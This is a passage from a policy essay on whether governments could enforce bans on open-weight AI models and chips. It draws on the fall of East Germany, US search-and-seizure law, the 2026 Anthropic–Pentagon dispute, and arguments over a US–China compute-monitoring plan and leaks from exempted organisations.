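East Germany had about as much information on its citizens as a state could gather before computers. In June 1989 the Stasi told the country's leaders that about 160 opposition groups had some 2,500 active members, including a hard core of about 60. It also kept lists of about 86,000 people to arrest, intern or watch in a crisis. The government still lost control of the country by the end of the year.

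The turning point came on 9 October, when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities had some 8,000 police, soldiers and militia ready to stop them, but the local commanders asked Berlin for a decision, didn't get one in time, and pulled back. The Soviet Union had sent tanks against East German protesters in 1953, but this time it had made clear that it would not. A month later, crowds gathered at the Berlin Wall after an official mistakenly announced that people could cross immediately. Harald Jäger, the Stasi officer in charge of passport control at one crossing, kept telephoning his superiors, got no useful answer, and opened the gate.

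Patel is only partly right that the Wall fell because guards refused to shoot. Some men in Leipzig were reluctant, and Jäger made his own decision, but their superiors had also failed to give a clear order. Perfectly obedient machines would have solved the problem of guards who hesitated or acted on their own, but not the lack of a clear order. Without one, they might have stayed at the gate all night.

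Jäger's decision mattered because he could depart from his last order. A machine that kept following its last order would have kept the gate shut. So AI enforcers would help a regime most when its leaders are determined but its staff are not. When the leaders themselves have lost confidence, the result would depend on what the machines do by default.

### Punishing a few holders

A government that can't punish a million people might choose to punish a few hundred conspicuous ones. American record companies tried this between 2003 and 2008, when they took legal action against about 35,000 of the tens of millions of people who shared music. They began with those who shared the most.

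Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity*, followed more than 2,000 users of file-sharing networks through the early part of the campaign of legal threats. Most of the heavy sharers, who were the most visible users, cut back sharply in response. But the networks still offered plenty of music, because a few people are enough to keep a song available.

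Selective enforcement would probably work better against companies, universities, newspapers and other organisations that rely on AI models for their work. They have money to lose, and their lawyers, insurers and banks would press them to comply long before any inspection. If the state prosecuted 500 organisations a year, it would use less than half a percent of the Crown Court's capacity, and most of the others would probably stop using the models after seeing the first few convictions.

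The remaining users would be people with a copy at home, who could still use it to write, translate or program but couldn't openly build a product on it, hire people to improve it or offer it to the public.

### Whether that would be enough for a consolidator

Whether ending organised use is enough depends on why the consolidator wanted the ban. It probably is enough if the aim is to stay far ahead of everyone else in economic or military power. People who see open weights as protection against concentrated power are mostly counting on companies and institutions that can compete, and selective enforcement would remove those competitors.

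If the aim is to stop anyone from using a model to make a biological weapon, it is not nearly enough. The person to worry about probably doesn't run a company and may be the hardest to deter.

A consolidator that mainly fears political opposition would be somewhere in between. Surviving copies would help dissidents work without a hosted service that records their questions. If the government weakened, people could also bring the models back into use within days, whereas rebuilding a confiscated chip industry would take years.

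But a ban that the state rarely enforces also lets it single out its opponents. With a million known holders and the capacity to prosecute 11,400 a year, officials would have to choose whom to charge, and they could start with journalists, organisers and business rivals. Everyone they charged might be guilty. A ruler who cared more about obedience than about removing the models might prefer to let the other holders keep their copies, so that they could be charged at any time.

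## Law, public consent and borders

Officials would need the legal power to compile a list of a million holders before they could choose whom on it to charge. In the United States, the main obstacle is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant to search a home, and a judge should issue one only if there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will find evidence of a crime.

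### What American police can collect

*Kyllo v. United States* (2001) is the closest precedent for searching people's homes for AI chips. In 1992 federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under lamps in his Oregon home. They scanned the house from a car with a heat camera and found that part of it was unusually warm. A judge issued a warrant based on the scan, informants' tips and Kyllo's electricity bills, and the agents found more than 100 plants. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the scan was itself a search and needed a warrant, because the agents had used a device not in general public use to learn about the inside of a home. An H100 running constantly gives off about as much heat as one strong grow lamp, so police who scanned houses for chips would face the same rule.

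Using electricity meters to look for chips would raise a similar problem. The city-owned utility in Naperville, Illinois, recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes and kept the readings for up to three years. EFF points out that such readings reveal details of home life that the government could otherwise learn only by going inside. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that collecting the readings was a search, but a reasonable one that needed no warrant. The city wanted the data to run its grid, not to prosecute anyone. The judges added that they might decide differently if the readings were more frequent or police could get them more easily, so a programme that used meters to find chips would be much harder to defend.

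In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court considered 127 days of location records that the FBI had obtained from a robbery suspect's phone companies without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search, even though the records belonged to the companies, and that police generally need a warrant to obtain such records. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended this to location data that Google stores, even when the data covers only two hours. The Court compared the data to emails and documents, which people reasonably regard as their own even when they are on Google's servers. That comparison would probably help someone who kept a model in cloud storage.

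The Fourth Amendment would hinder a search for model files in homes much more than a search for chips in data centres, because companies that hold chips have less protection. The Supreme Court still gives bank records less protection than location data, so investigators can usually get records of chip purchases without showing probable cause. In 1986 the Court let environmental inspectors photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant. It also allows inspections without warrants in a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and gun dealing, and Congress could try to add AI chips to that list.

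Agencies can avoid some of these rules by buying data. Carpenter and Chatrie both concerned records that police had demanded from a company. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought phone location data without a warrant and did not think Carpenter required one. Military agencies have also bought internet traffic records, which can show the servers a connection has contacted. The House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 in April 2024 to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

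Purchased records might produce a list of suspects, but police would still need a warrant to search their homes. In the earlier example of a nationwide scan when 10,000 people still had the model, fewer than one in 250 of those flagged had it, which is far too few for probable cause. If the software narrowed a seized customer list until 97 percent of the names were right, that would easily be enough.

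The penalty for breaking these rules is also limited. A judge can exclude evidence from an illegal search, but there are exceptions. In Chatrie's case, the trial judge thought the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. Exclusion also matters only if the government wants a conviction. Police generally don't have to return contraband, so a government that cared more about removing chips than punishing their owners could keep the chips even if it lost every case.

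### If the government ignored or rewrote the law

Legislatures can expand surveillance quickly after an attack. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after 11 September 2001, with only one senator voting against it. If an AI model had just helped someone kill thousands of people, a possession ban might pass just as easily.

Dropping the warrant requirement would give investigators access to more records and save some paperwork, but they would still have to examine the computers, and the alerts would be no more accurate. The federal government would also still need the states' help, because it employs only about one in seven American police officers. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not order local sheriffs to run background checks on handgun buyers. A state whose voters opposed an AI ban could likewise decline to have its police enforce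 the ban, as New York did with Prohibition in 1923.

Marijuana law in the United States shows that a ban can go largely unenforced even when violators are easy to find. Possession is generally still a federal crime, but about half the states let adults buy marijuana for recreational use. Many shops sell it openly, and federal agents rarely pursue users.

A government could try to replace consent with fear, as East Germany did, and software would reduce the number of informers it needed. But people who fear surveillance have more reason to want an AI model that nobody can monitor, so repression would raise the benefit of keeping a banned model as well as the chance of being punished for it.

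### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government that wants AI to read everyone's records also needs a company to supply the AI. In 2026 Anthropic tried to use its position as a supplier to limit surveillance. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute in detail. "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

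American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

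Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without its restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. According to WFMD, a Pentagon spokesman said that month that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and noted that such surveillance was illegal.

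Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It allowed use for all lawful purposes, though OpenAI said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance. Critics replied that the law already permitted a good deal of surveillance. A few days later, OpenAI announced an additional clause barring intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) could not use its services without a further agreement. The new clause addresses the gap in American law on purchased data, but it covers only intentional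 surveillance, and OpenAI would have to find out about a violation before it could object. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which covers adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

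On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the second law, by two votes to one. The majority held that this law covers any supplier who might restrict how its product works, even with good intentions (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse thinks it probably will, because the full court has reversed several rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

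### How much a supplier can prevent

Anthropic's refusal did little to limit what the Pentagon could do. The restrictions existed only in the contract. According to the California court, Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and could not alter or shut down a model it had already delivered. Its main power was to refuse to supply the next version.

The Pentagon also had another supplier almost immediately. Even if every American company had refused, it could have used an open-weight model, as Patel warned, though this might have meant ignoring the licence terms.

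Refusing the government's demands is also expensive for a company. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the penalties could cut the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the Washington case, warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

But the refusal made the Pentagon's terms a public issue, which probably helped produce OpenAI's additional clause. The government also still wanted Anthropic's technology. A Pentagon official told Amodei they were "very close" to a deal the day after Hegseth signed the designation, and the NSA reportedly began using the company's Mythos model in April. A supplier has some bargaining power, at least while no rival can match its product.

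The government's side also has a serious argument, made by Thayer (2026) in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, that the military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. On this view, elected officials and courts should decide what the military does, and a company that can veto their decisions is itself a concentration of power. The argument's weakness is that "lawful" covers so much. If agencies can legally buy records on millions of people, they could have AI read them all without breaking a promise to obey the law.

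### The argument over liberty in Plan A

Plan A is intended partly to prevent a concentration of power. Its critics think it would create the equipment for mass surveillance and then rely on governments not to use it.

The plan would let governments monitor what data centres are doing. Some users would get zero data retention, meaning that nobody stores their conversations with an AI. One critic points out that this would cover very little of the computing power. At the largest scale in the plan, 100,000 H100-equivalents would have the full guarantee, or about one in a million, while 100 million would have a weaker, probabilistic version and 100 billion would have no such protection. The plan explains in detail how the United States and China would deter each other from breaking the deal, with each able to destroy the other's chips, but it has no comparable way to make either country keep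 its privacy promises.

Another critic argues more generally that any plan to control AI while protecting privacy could be replaced by an otherwise identical plan that lets the governments in charge keep the data and the power. Those governments would be better off under the second plan, and the people it would harm have no part in the negotiations. For example, the United States and China could monitor each other's chips honestly while each spied on its own citizens.

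Critics also object to losing new models that people can run themselves. They compare these models to encryption, which protects even people who never think about it. If many ordinary people run their own models, nobody looks suspicious for doing so, and everyone else can switch to local models if hosted services become unsafe. Few people run models at home today, but small companies use open weights to offer private services.

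The drafters reply that critics are comparing Plan A with an ideal world, when the realistic alternatives are worse. Without a deal, they expect a few companies or governments to control the most capable AI, while the public knows little about how they trained it. They argue that Plan A would make abuse easier to notice by spreading frontier AI across more companies and countries and making its research public, and that power shared among several governments, some of them democracies, is much less dangerous than one dictator holding it. Other defenders add that the American government can already obtain many conversations with hosted models, and that companies in different countries could compete to offer better privacy.

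The drafters also concede that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on new open-weight models and with far more private use. One of them expects that terrorists would then probably engineer pandemics eventually, but thinks defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes.

The critics are right about the incentives, though the same problem affects any arrangement that powerful governments run, including the present one. Plan A would make it easier for a government to start spying, because once monitoring equipment is in every large data centre, the government would only have to break a promise. Open-weight models would give people some protection that doesn't depend on that promise. If the drafters are right that the plan can work without the ban, the case for including it depends mainly on how likely someone is to use an open-weight model for an attack.

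### Copies and suppliers abroad

A ban in one country does not remove copies or suppliers in other countries. Extradition treaties usually apply only to acts that are crimes in both countries, so a government could not expect another to hand over someone who had published a model legally there. It could block foreign repositories, as China blocks Hugging Face, but a single copy that got through could be duplicated inside the country.

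American officers can usually search travellers' phones and computers at the border without a warrant, so the law does little to hinder enforcement there. In the 2024 fiscal year they searched about 47,000 devices among more than 420 million travellers, or roughly one search for every 9,000 people. Even searching every traveller would not stop people from downloading AI models over the internet.

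The United States has much more influence abroad over chips than over AI models. For example, it persuaded the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. No company has comparable control over the copying of model files.

| | National ban | US–Chinese agreement | Single world authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it must monitor | Holders at home, imports and foreign downloads | Chips in both countries, secret government projects and shipments to third countries | Chips everywhere, and people's computers too if it bans model files |
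| Whom it must persuade | Its own legislature, courts, police and public | Both governments, each of which must trust its checks on the other | Nearly every government, including all the nuclear powers |
| Whom it must coerce | Holders at home | Holders at home, and third countries that host chips or publish models | Any country that refuses |
| Where copies could survive | Every other country | Third countries and secret projects | Hidden copies and exempt organisations |

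A US–Chinese agreement would cover the two countries that develop most of the leading models. But critics of Plan A doubt that China would accept such an intrusive agreement while it believes it can catch up. They also note that the plan doesn't specify how the two governments would settle disputes before destroying each other's chips. Experts could argue for months about whether a training run was dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. The drafters answer that whichever country is behind will have a strong reason to want a deal, and they say they would welcome a better procedure for settling disputes.

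Countries outside the agreement would remain a problem. If the agreement controlled 95 percent of today's AI computing power, the other 5 percent would be about a million H100-equivalents, enough to run 25,000 to 50,000 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro at once. That might be tolerable if the aim was to stay ahead. These countries would be a bigger problem for a ban on model files, because a single country that allowed a public repository could supply the rest of the world.

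A world authority would leave no foreign suppliers of banned models or chips, but creating one would be extremely difficult. Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Nuclear weapons programmes are also much easier to find than model files, because they need large facilities and rare materials. A world authority would also have no outsiders to expose its failures, as foreign scientists exposed illegal CFC-11 production in China. People who wanted to escape it, like those who fled East Germany, would have no other country to go to.

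### Exemptions for armies, agencies and favoured firms

Any realistic ban would exempt some organisations. Armies and intelligence agencies would insist on exemptions, and the government would probably want a few companies to continue developing AI. A model could leak from any of these organisations.

Both AI models and government hacking tools have leaked. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. The NSA kept a method of breaking into Windows computers for its own use until a group called the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. The next month, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals.

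Suppose each exempt organisation has a 1 percent chance of leaking a banned model in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is 87 percent a year. With ten, it is about 10 percent a year, but 63 percent over a decade. After one leak, the state would have to start searching for copies again. Leaked chips would matter less, because nobody can copy them.

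Exemptions would also make it harder to find people who hold banned models or chips without one. If exempt companies could legally sell AI-written work, having such work would no longer be good evidence of a violation, because it could have been bought legally.

Companies that kept their access would have a strong reason not to upset the government. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance after 18 months of checks, then declared it a supply-chain risk within a week of the company's refusal. A company that needed official approval to hold advanced models would have even more to lose. A consolidator could reduce the risk of leaks by exempting ten organisations instead of 200, but those ten would then have the most capable AI almost to themselves and would need the government's permission to keep it.
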